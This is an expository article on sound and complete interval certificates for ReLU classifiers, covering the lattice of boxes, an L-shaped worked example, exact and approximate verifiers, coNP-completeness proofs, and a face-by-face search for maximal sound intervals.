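# Sound and complete interval certificates for neural network classifiers, and why one optimum is easy to find and the other hard

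## The two kinds of interval certificate

An interval certificate describes how a classifier's prediction behaves around a particular input. It is a box, with one range of values for each coordinate of the input. The certificate is sound if the prediction never changes inside the box, and complete if the prediction always changes outside it. *Interval Certifications for Multilayered Perceptrons via Lattice Traversal* (Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues, 2026) compares the two and reports that the smallest complete box is far easier to find than the largest sound one.

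Interval certificates grew out of work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a neural network misclassifies them. A sound box around an input contains no adversarial examples. A complete box contains every input that receives the same prediction as the original.

### Classifiers and class regions

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed set. A neural network classifier computes a score for each label and predicts the label with the highest score. Papamichail and colleagues work with multilayer perceptrons, in which each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

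An input is a list of n numbers, y = (y₁, …, yₙ), and the input domain D is the set of inputs that can occur. D is a box. For greyscale images with 784 pixels, it is the product of 784 ranges, each from 0 to 255. For a fixed input x in D, the class region R is the set of all inputs in D to which the classifier gives the same prediction as x.

R is defined by the network's labels, even where they are wrong. If the network classifies some handwritten sevens as ones, those sevens belong to the region for ones. R can also have dents, holes and separate pieces in distant parts of D. Nobody has a list of the inputs in R. Running the network gives the label of any single input, but it takes further work to establish what holds across a whole box.

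If two labels tie for the highest score, the input counts as a member of both regions. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses the same convention. Because a perceptron's scores vary continuously with the input, including ties means that R contains its own boundary, and a box that grows inside R can stop exactly there. Without the boundary, a box could always grow a little further, and there might be no biggest one.

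A certificate that relies on R in exact real arithmetic applies to the network as a mathematical function, but it may not hold for the program that runs the network, because the program rounds. Rounded sums depend on the order of addition. Under one rounding mode, for example, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues prove that a guarantee about the exact function need not hold for the running program, and they construct networks whose labels flip only in a particular computing environment.

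### Sound and complete intervals

An interval, or box, is a product of ranges [a₁, b₁] × … × [aₙ, bₙ] that contains x and lies inside D. An interval I is sound if I ⊆ R, which means that every input in I receives the same prediction as x. An interval J is complete if R ⊆ J, so any input outside J receives a different prediction from x.

Lying in a sound interval is sufficient for the prediction, and lying in a complete interval is necessary for it. The two inclusions give I ⊆ R ⊆ J, so every sound interval lies inside every complete interval. A single complete interval therefore bounds every sound interval in each coordinate. *Are Safety Guarantees in Neural Networks Safe?* (Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the first paper, uses complete intervals as upper bounds on a robustness certificate. An interval can be both sound and complete only if it equals R, which requires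 the class region to be a box.

Sound interval certificates are an old idea. In *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, Leino (2023) gives the standard definition of local robustness, under which a classifier is ε-locally robust at x if every input closer to x than ε has the same label as x. If distance is the largest change in any single coordinate, the inputs within distance r of x form a box that extends equally far from x in every coordinate, known as a symmetric interval or ℓ∞ ball. A sound interval need not be symmetric, and can extend further in coordinates that hardly affect the prediction than in those that affect it more.

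Unequal ranges of this kind had already appeared in research on explaining predictions. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) starts from a set of coordinates whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other coordinates take. It then widens each of these values into a range that cannot grow without losing the guarantee. In one example, the range for the first coordinate is [3.4, 6.6]. For numerical inputs, these ranges and the full ranges of the other coordinates together form a sound interval.

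### The order of the intervals

Inclusion orders the intervals around x. The smallest is {x}, in which every range is a single value, and the largest is D. The interval {x} is trivially sound because x is the only input in it, and D is trivially complete because no input lies outside it. Neither gives any information about the network. A useful sound interval is much larger than {x}, and a useful complete interval is much smaller than D.

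This is a partial order, since each of two intervals may contain points outside the other. Any two intervals have a meet and a join. The meet is their intersection, the largest interval inside both. If the ranges in coordinate i are [aᵢ, bᵢ] and [a′ᵢ, b′ᵢ], the meet has the range [max(aᵢ, a′ᵢ), min(bᵢ, b′ᵢ)]. It is never empty, because both intervals contain x. The join is the smallest interval that contains both, and its range is [min(aᵢ, a′ᵢ), max(bᵢ, b′ᵢ)]. The join is usually bigger than the union, because the union of two boxes is seldom a box and the join fills in the missing corners. An ordered set with meets and joins is called a lattice, which explains the term "lattice traversal" in the first paper's title.

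Any interval inside a sound interval is sound, and any interval containing a complete interval is complete. The intersection of any collection of complete intervals is also complete, because R lies inside each of them and therefore inside their intersection. Intersecting all complete intervals gives the least complete interval, which every other complete interval contains. This is the bounding box of R, whose range in each coordinate runs from the smallest value that coordinate takes in R to the largest.

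The join of two sound intervals is not always sound, because the corners it fills in may lie outside R. There may therefore be no matching greatest sound interval, and there can be many maximal ones, meaning sound intervals that are not contained in any larger sound interval. The largest sound interval is a sound interval of greatest size, measured by volume unless another measure is specified.

### An L-shaped class region

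Let D = [0,10] × [0,10] and x = (1, 1), and let the class region be

R = ([0,6] × [0,2]) ∪ ([0,2] × [0,4]).

R is a low, wide rectangle and a tall, narrow one that overlap in the bottom left corner of D, so it has the shape of an L. A very small network produces it. Take two labels, give the second a constant score of 0, and give the first the score

s(y) = max( min(6 − y₁, 2 − y₂), min(2 − y₁, 4 − y₂) ).

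Within D, the first minimum is non-negative exactly on the wide rectangle, where y₁ is at most 6 and y₂ is at most 2. The second minimum is non-negative exactly on the tall rectangle. The maximum is non-negative when at least one of the two minima is, so s(y) ≥ 0 exactly on R. At x the score is max(min(5, 1), min(1, 3)) = 1.

ReLUs can express this score because min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b) and max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). Substituting gives

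s(y) = 2 − y₁ − h₂ + ReLU(4 − h₁ + h₂), with h₁ = ReLU(4 − y₁ + y₂) and h₂ = ReLU(y₂ − y₁ − 2),

which a perceptron with two hidden layers can compute.

If a point belongs to R, so does every point of D whose coordinates are no larger. An interval is therefore sound exactly when its upper right corner lies in R, that is, in one of the two rectangles. So the maximal sound intervals are the two rectangles, with areas 12 and 8. Their join, [0,6] × [0,4], is not sound because it contains the point (5, 3), where the score is −1. But it is the bounding box of R and hence the least complete interval.

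| Box | Area | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| {(1, 1)} | 0 | yes | no |
| [0,2] × [0,4] | 8 | yes, maximal | no |
| [0,6] × [0,2] | 12 | yes, largest | no |
| [0,4] × [0,3] | 12 | no | no |
| [0,6] × [0,4] | 24 | no | yes, least |
| D | 100 | no | yes |

R has area 16, and the largest sound interval covers three quarters of R. A third of the least complete interval is a notch where the network predicts the other label. The largest symmetric sound interval around x is [0,2] × [0,2], which has area 4.

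The box [0,4] × [0,3] is not sound, because it contains (3, 3), which has the other label, and not complete, because it misses (5, 1), which has the same label as x. Most boxes are neither sound nor complete. Suppose the coordinates take only whole values from 0 to 10, which makes D a grid with 11 levels. Each range around x has 2 possible lower ends and 10 possible upper ends, so there are 20 × 20 = 400 intervals. Of these, 64 are sound, 35 are complete and 301 are neither. For an image with 784 pixels and 256 levels per pixel, the number of intervals around any x is at least 256 to the power 784, which has 1,889 digits, so there are too many to check one by one.

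### What depends on x and what does not

The maximal sound intervals depend on the input x. If x is (5, 1) instead of (1, 1), a sound interval must extend to at least 5 in the first coordinate, so it cannot extend above 2 in the second, and the only maximal sound interval is [0,6] × [0,2]. For (1, 3), the only one is [0,2] × [0,4]. The least complete interval is [0,6] × [0,4] for all three inputs, because it depends only on R, which is the same for all inputs with the same prediction. It therefore has to be computed only once per class, while each new input needs its own sound interval.

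The drawback is that remote parts of the class affect the complete interval. Adding the small square [8,9] × [8,9] to the region R of the example does not change the maximal sound intervals around (1, 1), because a box that reached from (1, 1) into the new square would also contain (5, 5), which has the other label. But the least complete interval grows to [0,9] × [0,9], and its area rises from 24 to 81, although the area of R grows by only 1. If R touches every face of D, the only complete interval is D itself, so the certificate is worthless.

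### Other meanings of "sound" and "complete"

Robustness researchers already used the words "sound" and "complete" for verifiers, which are programs that decide whether a box contains an input with a given prediction. Szász and colleagues call a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network predictions, describes soundness as "no false positives" and completeness as "no false negatives". Theoretical papers treat a verifier as an oracle, ignoring how it works, and count each use as one oracle call.

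The annual verification competition penalizes an incorrect result far more than a failure to decide. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that a tool earned 10 points for correctly proving that a property holds or for finding a valid counterexample. It earned nothing for "unknown" and lost 150 points for an incorrect result, which cancelled the points from fifteen correct ones.

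"Sound" and "complete" follow the same logical pattern for intervals and for verifiers. In Leino's definition, a checking procedure is sound if the inputs it certifies as robust are a subset of those that really are robust. Similarly, a sound interval lies inside the true region, and a complete one contains it. But the terms describe a box in one case and a program in the other, and any combination is possible. For example, a verifier that is incomplete as a program can still prove that an interval is complete.

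To avoid sentences of that sort, the term "exact verifier" is useful for a program that always ends with a correct yes or no, the kind that the literature calls sound and complete. An approximate verifier is faster. Its proofs are correct, but it may answer "unknown". (Further meanings are in circulation. Leino also speaks of a procedure as complete on a family of networks, and Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, apply "complete" to a set of robustness requirements.)

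Interval bound propagation (IBP) is also likely to cause confusion, because it too works with boxes. As Mirman and colleagues explain, it starts from a box of inputs and replaces each operation of the network with its counterpart for ranges, so that every step produces a range certain to contain all the values that can occur there. The boxes it computes enclose intermediate results and outputs, whereas an interval certificate is a box of inputs. IBP is still widely used, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) assesses the training methods built on it. *TorchLean* (2026), a formalization of neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, also uses the word "soundness". Its theorem "IBP certificate soundness" states that the network's values stay inside the propagated boxes, but does not address whether the prediction changes.

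The box [0,6] × [0,2] from the example shows the difference. It is a sound interval, and the score s runs from 0 to 2 over it. Propagation through the ReLU formula gives h₁ the range [0, 6] and h₂ the single value 0. The last term, ReLU(4 − h₁ + h₂), then has the range [0, 4], and 2 − y₁ − h₂ has the range [−4, 2]. Their sum, the score, gets the range [−4, 6]. This range contains every true value, so the propagation is sound, but it also contains negative numbers, so it doesn't prove that the interval is sound. A score of −4 would require y₁ = 6 and a last term of 0, but at y₁ = 6 the last term is always 4. The method misses this dependence because it handles each range separately.

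The failure depends on how the network computes its score. The same method returns exactly [0, 2] when applied to the formula with minima and maxima, and the proof succeeds. But rewriting the network cannot remove every failure. Mirman and colleagues prove that for any neural network that classifies just three points, there is a true robustness requirement on those points that interval analysis cannot prove.

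### Where the pairing comes from

Merkouris Papamichail, Konstantinos Varsos, Giorgos Flouris and João Marques-Silva submitted the first of their two papers on 9 April 2026. They identify sound certification with the familiar problem of adversarial robustness and state that complete certifications "have not been examined in the literature". This claim is more accurate for the pairing of sound and complete certificates and the use of a lattice to study them than for the underlying idea, since other researchers had already bounded class regions from outside.

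Papamichail and colleagues treat the search for a certificate as a walk through the lattice, in which one operation proposes a new interval and a verifier checks it. They claim that the walk ends at a maximal sound interval or a minimal complete one if the verifier is formal. They find that computing the minimum complete interval takes a polynomial number of oracle calls, but they prove "strong intractability results" for finding an optimal sound interval. They also give logarithmic algorithms for symmetric intervals, and they built a system, ParallelepipedoNN, to test the approach.

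In the companion paper of 22 June 2026, Papamichail and colleagues use the name "dual certification" for an interval that includes all instances of a class. They introduce a different measure of size, the apothem, and claim that an algorithm can find a certificate that is optimal by that measure with a number of oracle calls linear in the diameter of the input domain. For volume, they report that no oracle-based algorithm can find the optimum, even if oracle calls take no time. On a finite grid, an exhaustive search would eventually find it, so the claim must be about algorithms that finish in a reasonable time.

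## Checking whether an interval is sound or complete

To check an interval I for soundness, a verifier searches I for an input that the network classifies differently from x. To check an interval J for completeness, it searches outside J for an input that the network classifies the same as x. If it finds one, running the network once on that input confirms the failure. If no such input exists, the verifier has to rule out infinitely many inputs, which accounts for nearly all the difficulty of verification.

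### The two questions

Let c be the label predicted at x, and let f_c(y) be its score at the input y. Because ties count as members of both regions, R consists of the inputs at which f_c(y) ≥ f_j(y) for every other label j. The sound check asks:

Is there an input y in I with f_j(y) > f_c(y) for some label j ≠ c?

The complete check asks:

Is there an input y in D, outside J, with f_c(y) ≥ f_j(y) for every label j ≠ c?

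In both cases "no" means that the interval passes.

With ten labels, the sound check splits into nine searches of the same box, one for each rival label. The complete check searches outside the box for an input that matches or beats all nine rivals at once, so it does not split by label. It splits by region instead, because the outside of a box is not a box. An input lies outside J = [a₁, b₁] × … × [aₙ, bₙ] if, for at least one i, its ith coordinate is below aᵢ or above bᵢ. Each of these 2n conditions defines a slab, the part of D beyond one face of J. A face of J that lies on a face of D has no slab, so the outside is a union of at most 2n slabs, or 1,568 for an image with 784 pixels. The slabs overlap harmlessly near the corners of D.

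Current verifiers accept both kinds of query. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that a query in the competition's format describes the counterexample to look for. The format allows alternatives in both the input and output conditions. A sound check lists the rival labels as alternatives, and a complete check can list the slabs. A complete check therefore needs one oracle call if the oracle accepts such lists, and at most 2n calls if it accepts one box at a time.

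### Both checks on the L-shaped region

In the L-shaped example, D is [0,10] × [0,10], x is (1, 1), and an input has the same prediction as x when

s(y) = max( min(6 − y₁, 2 − y₂), min(2 − y₁, 4 − y₂) )

is at least 0. On the box [0,5] × [0,2], 6 − y₁ is at least 1 and 2 − y₂ is at least 0, so s is never negative and the box passes the sound check. The taller box [0,5] × [0,4] fails it at (5, 3), where the score is −1.

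The complete check on [0,5] × [0,4] covers only two slabs, because the box's left and bottom faces lie on faces of D. In the slab above the box, y₂ is greater than 4, so 2 − y₂ and 4 − y₂ are both negative, and so is the score. The slab to the right, where y₁ is greater than 5, contains the point (5.5, 1). Its score is max(min(0.5, 1), min(−3.5, 3)) = 0.5, so it has the same prediction as x and the box is not complete. Moving the right face out to 6 makes the box complete, because beyond that face 6 − y₁ and 2 − y₁ are both negative, and so is the score. The new box, [0,6] × [0,4], is the least complete interval.

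### How an exact verifier answers

The formula with minima and maxima makes these answers easy to see. A verifier starts from the weights of the network, where the only steps that are not linear are the ReLUs. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, describe a standard way to express a ReLU with linear inequalities and one binary variable. Let u be the number that enters the ReLU, and suppose that u always lies between −M⁻ and M⁺. Write u = p − q, where p and q are at least 0, and let z be 0 or 1, with

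p ≤ M⁺(1 − z) and q ≤ M⁻z.

If z = 0, then q = 0 and p = u, so the ReLU is active. If z = 1, then p = 0 and u = −q, so the ReLU is inactive. In both cases p = ReLU(u). Sälzer and Lange point out that the constants M⁺ and M⁻ are certain to exist only if every input coordinate has a bounded range. Boxes and slabs inside D satisfy this condition, and interval bound propagation can be used to compute the constants.

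The conditions on the input and the comparison of scores are also linear, so the whole question becomes a mixed-integer linear program, a system of linear inequalities in which some variables must be integers. Once every z has a value, the rest is an ordinary linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. But N ReLUs allow 2ᴺ combinations of z values. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) observe in *Reluplex* that solvers that enumerate the cases do run into this growth in practice and can handle only very small networks.

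Branch and bound avoids most of the cases. It begins by letting each z take any value between 0 and 1. For a single ReLU, eliminating z then leaves

p ≥ 0, p ≥ u and p ≤ M⁺(u + M⁻)/(M⁺ + M⁻),

which describes a triangle with the graph of the ReLU along two of its sides. The relaxed problem admits every real behaviour of the network and some that cannot occur. Its lowest score is therefore a lower bound on the true lowest score. If the bound is at least 0, there is no counterexample and the verifier discards the case. Otherwise it picks a ReLU, splits the case into one where that ReLU is active and one where it is inactive, and computes a new bound for each. The complete check works the same way with the signs reversed: an upper bound below 0 rules out a slab.

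A ReLU is stable if its input cannot change sign in the region under study, and a stable ReLU needs no split. Splitting stops once every ReLU is stable, if not before. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) explains that the procedure is then exact because the remaining constraints are affine, so the relaxation no longer includes values the network cannot produce.

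Verifiers differ mainly in how they compute bounds and how they split. Katz and colleagues' Reluplex extends the simplex method for linear programs. It lets a ReLU's input and output be inconsistent temporarily, repairs them later, and splits only when necessary. In their experiments many ReLUs never mattered, which shrank the search by a factor of ten or more. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in 2025 and 2026, mostly avoids linear programming solvers and passes linear bounds from layer to layer on a graphics processor. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) adds a way to reuse those bounds to cut away parts of the input region. The α,β-CROWN team wrote in the 2025 competition report that this reduced problem size and running time by more than half when they verified functions that certify a controller's stability.

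Approximate verifiers compute a bound without splitting the problem into subproblems. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) ranks interval bound propagation as the method of this kind that needs the least computation.

### A small network by hand

The L-shaped region also came from a network with three ReLUs,

s(y) = 2 − y₁ − h₂ + ReLU(4 − h₁ + h₂), with h₁ = ReLU(4 − y₁ + y₂) and h₂ = ReLU(y₂ − y₁ − 2).

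The box [0,6] × [0,2] is sound, but interval bound propagation can only show that the score on it is at least −4. Branch and bound completes the proof with one split.

Over this box, the input of the first ReLU runs from −2 to 6, so that ReLU is unstable. The input of the second runs from −8 to 0, so h₂ = 0. The input of the last ReLU is then 4 − h₁, which runs from −2 to 4, so that ReLU is also unstable. The score simplifies to 2 − y₁ + ReLU(4 − h₁).

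A ReLU's output is never less than its input, so the score is at least 6 − y₁ − h₁. The triangle for the first ReLU, with M⁺ = 6 and M⁻ = 2, gives h₁ ≤ ¾(6 − y₁ + y₂). Together these yield

s(y) ≥ 1.5 − y₁/4 − 3y₂/4,

which is smallest at the corner (6, 2), where it equals −1.5. This is better than −4 but still negative, so the verifier splits on the first ReLU.

If that ReLU is active, h₁ = 4 − y₁ + y₂ and the score is 2 − y₁ + ReLU(y₁ − y₂). This is at least 2 − y₂, and y₂ is at most 2 in the box, so the score is at least 0. If the ReLU is inactive, h₁ = 0 and the score is 6 − y₁, which is also at least 0. The box is therefore sound, and the proof took two cases instead of the eight in a full enumeration.

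The complete check on [0,6] × [0,4] takes a little more work. In the slab to the right, y₁ is greater than 6 and at most 10, while y₂ runs over its whole range from 0 to 10. The three ReLU inputs now have ranges of about [−6, 8], [−12, 2] and [−4, 6], so none of the ReLUs is stable at the start. Splitting on the first two gives these cases:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Score | Why it is negative |
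|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | 6 − y₁ | y₁ > 6 |
| active | inactive | the larger of 2 − y₁ and 2 − y₂ | y₁ > 6, and y₂ ≥ y₁ − 4 > 2 |
| active | active | 4 − y₂ | y₂ ≥ y₁ + 2 > 8 |

The fourth combination, with the first ReLU inactive and the second active, cannot occur because it requires both y₂ ≤ y₁ − 4 and y₂ ≥ y₁ + 2. No input in this slab has the same prediction as x. The same is true of the slab above the box, so the box is complete.

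### Ties and open faces

A slab does not include the face it starts from. If the verifier searched the closed region y₁ ≥ 6, it would find the point (6, 1), whose score is 0. That point is a tie, so it belongs to R, but it is also in the box and so is not evidence against completeness. The least complete interval touches R on every face, so it would fail a check with closed slabs unless it filled D.

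In the sound check, a counterexample must give a rival label a strictly higher score. Maximal sound intervals other than D always contain ties, so a search that accepted ties as counterexamples would reject all of them. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* uses a robustness test that does rule out ties, because it requires the lead over every rival label to stay positive throughout the region.

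Linear programming solvers usually accept only ≤ and ≥, so one way to handle a strict inequality is to add an extra variable. To decide whether y₁ > 6 is compatible with the other constraints, the solver replaces it with y₁ ≥ 6 + e and maximizes e. The constraints are compatible exactly when the largest e is positive. Sälzer and Lange use this kind of technique in their proofs. On a grid, the extra variable is unnecessary because y₁ > 6 just means that y₁ is at least the next level.

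Closing the inequality can also be acceptable as it stands, because it only adds candidates to the search, so a "no" still proves that the interval is sound or complete. Only a "yes" can be wrong. Alternatively, a verifier can start the closed slab slightly further out, at 6 + δ. If it finds nothing there, the box widened to 6 + δ is complete.

Boundary cases have caused trouble in the competition too. Ladner and colleagues report that earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke a constraint by a small tolerance. This could turn a question whose true answer was "no" into one with a valid "yes", and two tools with opposite answers could both count as right. From 2026 the submitted input has to satisfy its constraints exactly. (One tool that year, Agate, could not yet read strict inequalities at all.)

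### What verifiers can handle

When Katz and colleagues published Reluplex in 2017, dedicated tools could handle networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. They used Reluplex to verify properties of 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. The original runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query.

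That year α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94 percent. Its results on some of the benchmarks were as follows:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Queries solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| cersyve (control systems) | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| CORA (fully connected image classifiers) | 784 or 3,072 | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 152 of 180 |
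| CIFAR-100 (images) | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 (images) | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

Network size alone doesn't predict difficulty well. The largest network in the table, VGGNet16, has a perfect score, but some of its queries let only one pixel vary. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude queries that a simple method could prove, so their shares are lower than they would be for randomly chosen images.

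Ladner and colleagues describe a set of 60,000 queries on six networks trained to be easy to certify. This set gives a better impression of ordinary image queries. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each query and ran out of time on 2,994, about 5 percent overall and 14 percent for one of the networks. The competition took 60 queries from this set, chosen to include many hard ones, and the best tool solved 38.

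These figures mostly concern the sound check. The 60,000 queries allow each pixel to move by between 1/255 and 8/255 of its range. A slab covers the full range of every coordinate but one, which probably leaves far fewer ReLUs stable, as in the small network above. The closest thing to a complete check in the competition is cersyve, whose queries cover the entire state space of a control system. Three tools solved all 12 queries, but the systems have at most six dimensions. The competition offers very little evidence about complete checks on image classifiers.

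### NP and coNP

Complexity theory describes how the work of solving a problem grows in the worst case. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is bounded by a polynomial in the length of the problem's description. It belongs to coNP if every "no" has such a proof. Deciding whether a box contains a counterexample should belong to NP, since the counterexample itself is the proof. An interval is sound when its box contains no counterexample, so deciding whether it is sound should belong to coNP.

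A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. CoNP-complete is defined the same way, with coNP in place of NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any problem of either kind, and an algorithm for one would give algorithms for all. Most researchers believe that NP and coNP are different. If so, some sound intervals have no short proof of soundness in any proof system. According to Ladner and colleagues, a longer-term goal of the competition is to require tools to output checkable proofs when they find no counterexample. Such proofs may sometimes have to be very long.

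Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that verifying simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange agree with the result but found gaps in the proof. The original argument for membership in NP was to guess an input and run the network on it, but without a limit on the number of digits, that input might not be short. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLUs are active, which leaves a linear program. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one with polynomially many digits, so if a counterexample exists, a short one does too.

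### Why finding a counterexample is hard

Hardness proofs usually start from 3-SAT. An instance is a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables or their negations with "or", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause true. A network that encodes the formula takes one input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The difficult part is preventing the verifier from using values in between.

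Katz and colleagues included a small piece of network meant to enforce this, and Sälzer and Lange showed that it fails, since it also lets other values through. In their replacement, the network computes

g(x) = Σᵢ [ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½)] − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − vⱼ(x)).

The first sum runs over the n variables and the second over the clauses. For clause j, vⱼ(x) adds three terms, xᵢ for a plain variable and 1 − xᵢ for a negated one. Each square bracket equals the distance of xᵢ from ½, so it reaches its maximum of ½ only when xᵢ is 0 or 1. When every xᵢ is 0 or 1, the second sum subtracts 1 for each false clause. The output can therefore equal n/2 only at an assignment that satisfies the formula.

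The network has a single hidden layer and a single output, and the input region is a box. The conference version, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), already proved that the problem is NP-hard for one layer. Sälzer and Lange also prove that it stays NP-hard even when the weights and constants take only three values (one negative, one positive and zero), though their construction for that case needs more layers.

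Sälzer and Lange ask whether the output can equal n/2, whereas a sound check needs a strict inequality, but this gap is easy to close. Suppose that every clause contains three different variables and that no assignment satisfies the formula. For any x in the box, round each coordinate to the nearer of 0 and 1, and let d be the total distance moved. The first sum is then n/2 − d. The rounded assignment makes some clause false, so vⱼ for that clause is 0 at the rounded point and at most d at x. The second sum is therefore at least 1 − d, and it is also at least 0. Hence g(x) is at most n/2 − 1 everywhere in the box, while for a satisfiable formula it reaches n/2.

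Let the label of interest have the score s(x) = n/2 − ½ − g(x) and the only other label have the score 0. At the centre of the box, where every coordinate is ½, the first sum in g is 0, so s is positive for n ≥ 2. If the centre is the input to certify, the box [0,1]ⁿ is sound exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. Checking soundness is therefore coNP-complete, even for one hidden layer.

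Not every instance is slow to solve. The 2026 competition included 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas with between 2 and 100 variables, half of them satisfiable, and four tools solved all 100.

### The complete check is just as hard

The complete check is no easier than the sound check, even though it concerns the region where the network predicts something else. Adding one coordinate is enough to show this.

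Take any network score s(y) on a box D, and suppose the question is whether s is negative on all of D. Add a coordinate t between 0 and 1, and define a new classifier by the score

S(y, t) = max( s(y), ½ − t ),

again with a rival label whose score is always 0. One more ReLU can compute the maximum. Choose any y₀ in D and let the input to certify be (y₀, 0), where S is at least ½. Then ask whether the box D × [0, ½] is complete.

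Every face of this box lies on the boundary of the new domain except the face t = ½, so the only slab to search is t > ½. There ½ − t is negative, and S(y, t) ≥ 0 exactly when s(y) ≥ 0. The slab contains an input with the same prediction as (y₀, 0) exactly when s(y) ≥ 0 for some y in D. So D × [0, ½] is complete if and only if s is negative on all of D.

The 3-SAT network supplies a score for which that question is hard. With s(y) = g(y) − n/2 + ½, the score reaches ½ if the formula is satisfiable and never exceeds −½ if it is not. Deciding completeness would decide whether the formula is unsatisfiable. (Replacing the maximum with s(y) + n·ReLU(½ − t), and taking the centre of [0,1]ⁿ as y₀, gives the same result without adding a hidden layer.)

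The complete check also belongs to coNP. To prove that a box is not complete, it is enough to name a slab and the ReLUs that are active at some input of the class in that slab. A linear program confirms that such an input exists, using the extra variable e to handle the open face. Both checks are therefore coNP-complete, so the complexity of checking does not distinguish the two problems. Papamichail and colleagues measure the asymmetry they report in oracle calls, and it must come from the number of boxes that a search has to check.

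### Cases that take polynomial time

The problem is hard only if networks can grow in several ways at once. If the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit k, a verifier can try all 2ᵏ patterns of active and inactive ReLUs and solve a linear program for each. As Sälzer and Lange note, this takes polynomial time whatever the number of inputs.

Checking whether an interval is sound is also tractable for shallow networks with few inputs. In a network with one hidden layer of N ReLUs, each ReLU switches between active and inactive along a flat surface, which is a line if there are two inputs. N such surfaces cut n-dimensional space into at most C(N,0) + C(N,1) + … + C(N,n) pieces, where C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of N. The scores are linear on every piece, so the check needs only one linear program per piece and rival label. With 100 ReLUs and two inputs, there are at most 5,051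 pieces, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. Further hidden layers cut each piece again, but the number of pieces remains polynomial in the number of ReLUs if the numbers of inputs and layers are fixed.

The number of inputs appears in the exponent, so this enumeration is impractical for images. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved all 32 queries about a family of networks with two inputs, although the largest had 67 million parameters. That result is consistent with the dependence on the number of inputs, but the networks' special structure may also have helped. The complete check applies the same enumeration to each slab, which multiplies the work by at most 2n.

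## Growing a sound interval and shrinking a complete one

A verifier checks one box at a time, so finding a useful certificate also requires a search program to select the boxes. Papamichail and colleagues call their version "refine & verify". If a changed box passes the verifier's test, the program continues from that box. Otherwise, it returns to the previous one.

The simplest change moves one face of the box. Such moves are enough to reach a maximal sound interval from {x} and the least complete interval from D. We first assume that the verifier is exact and that D is a grid with k levels.

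### Growing from the input

The search starts with the box {x}, which is sound, and goes through its 2n faces in some order. It moves each face once, to the furthest position at which the box is still sound.

Binary search finds this position quickly. Any interval inside a sound interval is sound, so if the box passes with a face in one position, it passes with that face anywhere further in. The passing positions are therefore all further in than the failing ones, and each call on the middle remaining position rules out about half of those left.

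In the L-shaped example, R consists of the rectangles [0,6] × [0,2] and [0,2] × [0,4], and x is (1, 1). Let the coordinates take whole values from 0 to 10, and let the search take the right face first, then the top, left and bottom:

| Face | Box submitted | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| right | [1,6] × [1,1] | sound |
| right | [1,8] × [1,1] | fails at (8, 1) |
| right | [1,7] × [1,1] | fails at (7, 1) |
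| top | [1,6] × [1,6] | fails at (6, 6) |
| top | [1,6] × [1,3] | fails at (6, 3) |
| top | [1,6] × [1,2] | sound |
| left | [0,6] × [1,2] | sound |
| bottom | [0,6] × [0,2] | sound |

After eight calls the search ends with [0,6] × [0,2], which has area 12 and is the largest sound interval.

One pass always produces a maximal sound interval. Suppose a larger sound interval contained the final box. It would extend at least one level beyond the final box at some face. The search stopped moving that face because moving it one more level would have made the box unsound. Faces only move outwards, so the rejected box extended no further than the final box at any other face. It therefore lies inside the larger interval and must be sound, which is a contradiction. For the same reason, a second pass would change nothing, because a face that could not move when the box was small cannot move once the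 box is bigger.

### The order of the faces

If the search extends the top face before the right one, it ends with a different box. With the first coordinate fixed at 1, the top face can rise to 4. R is only 2 wide at that height, so the right face stops at 2. The resulting box, [0,2] × [0,4], is also maximal, but its area is 8, a third smaller than that of the other box.

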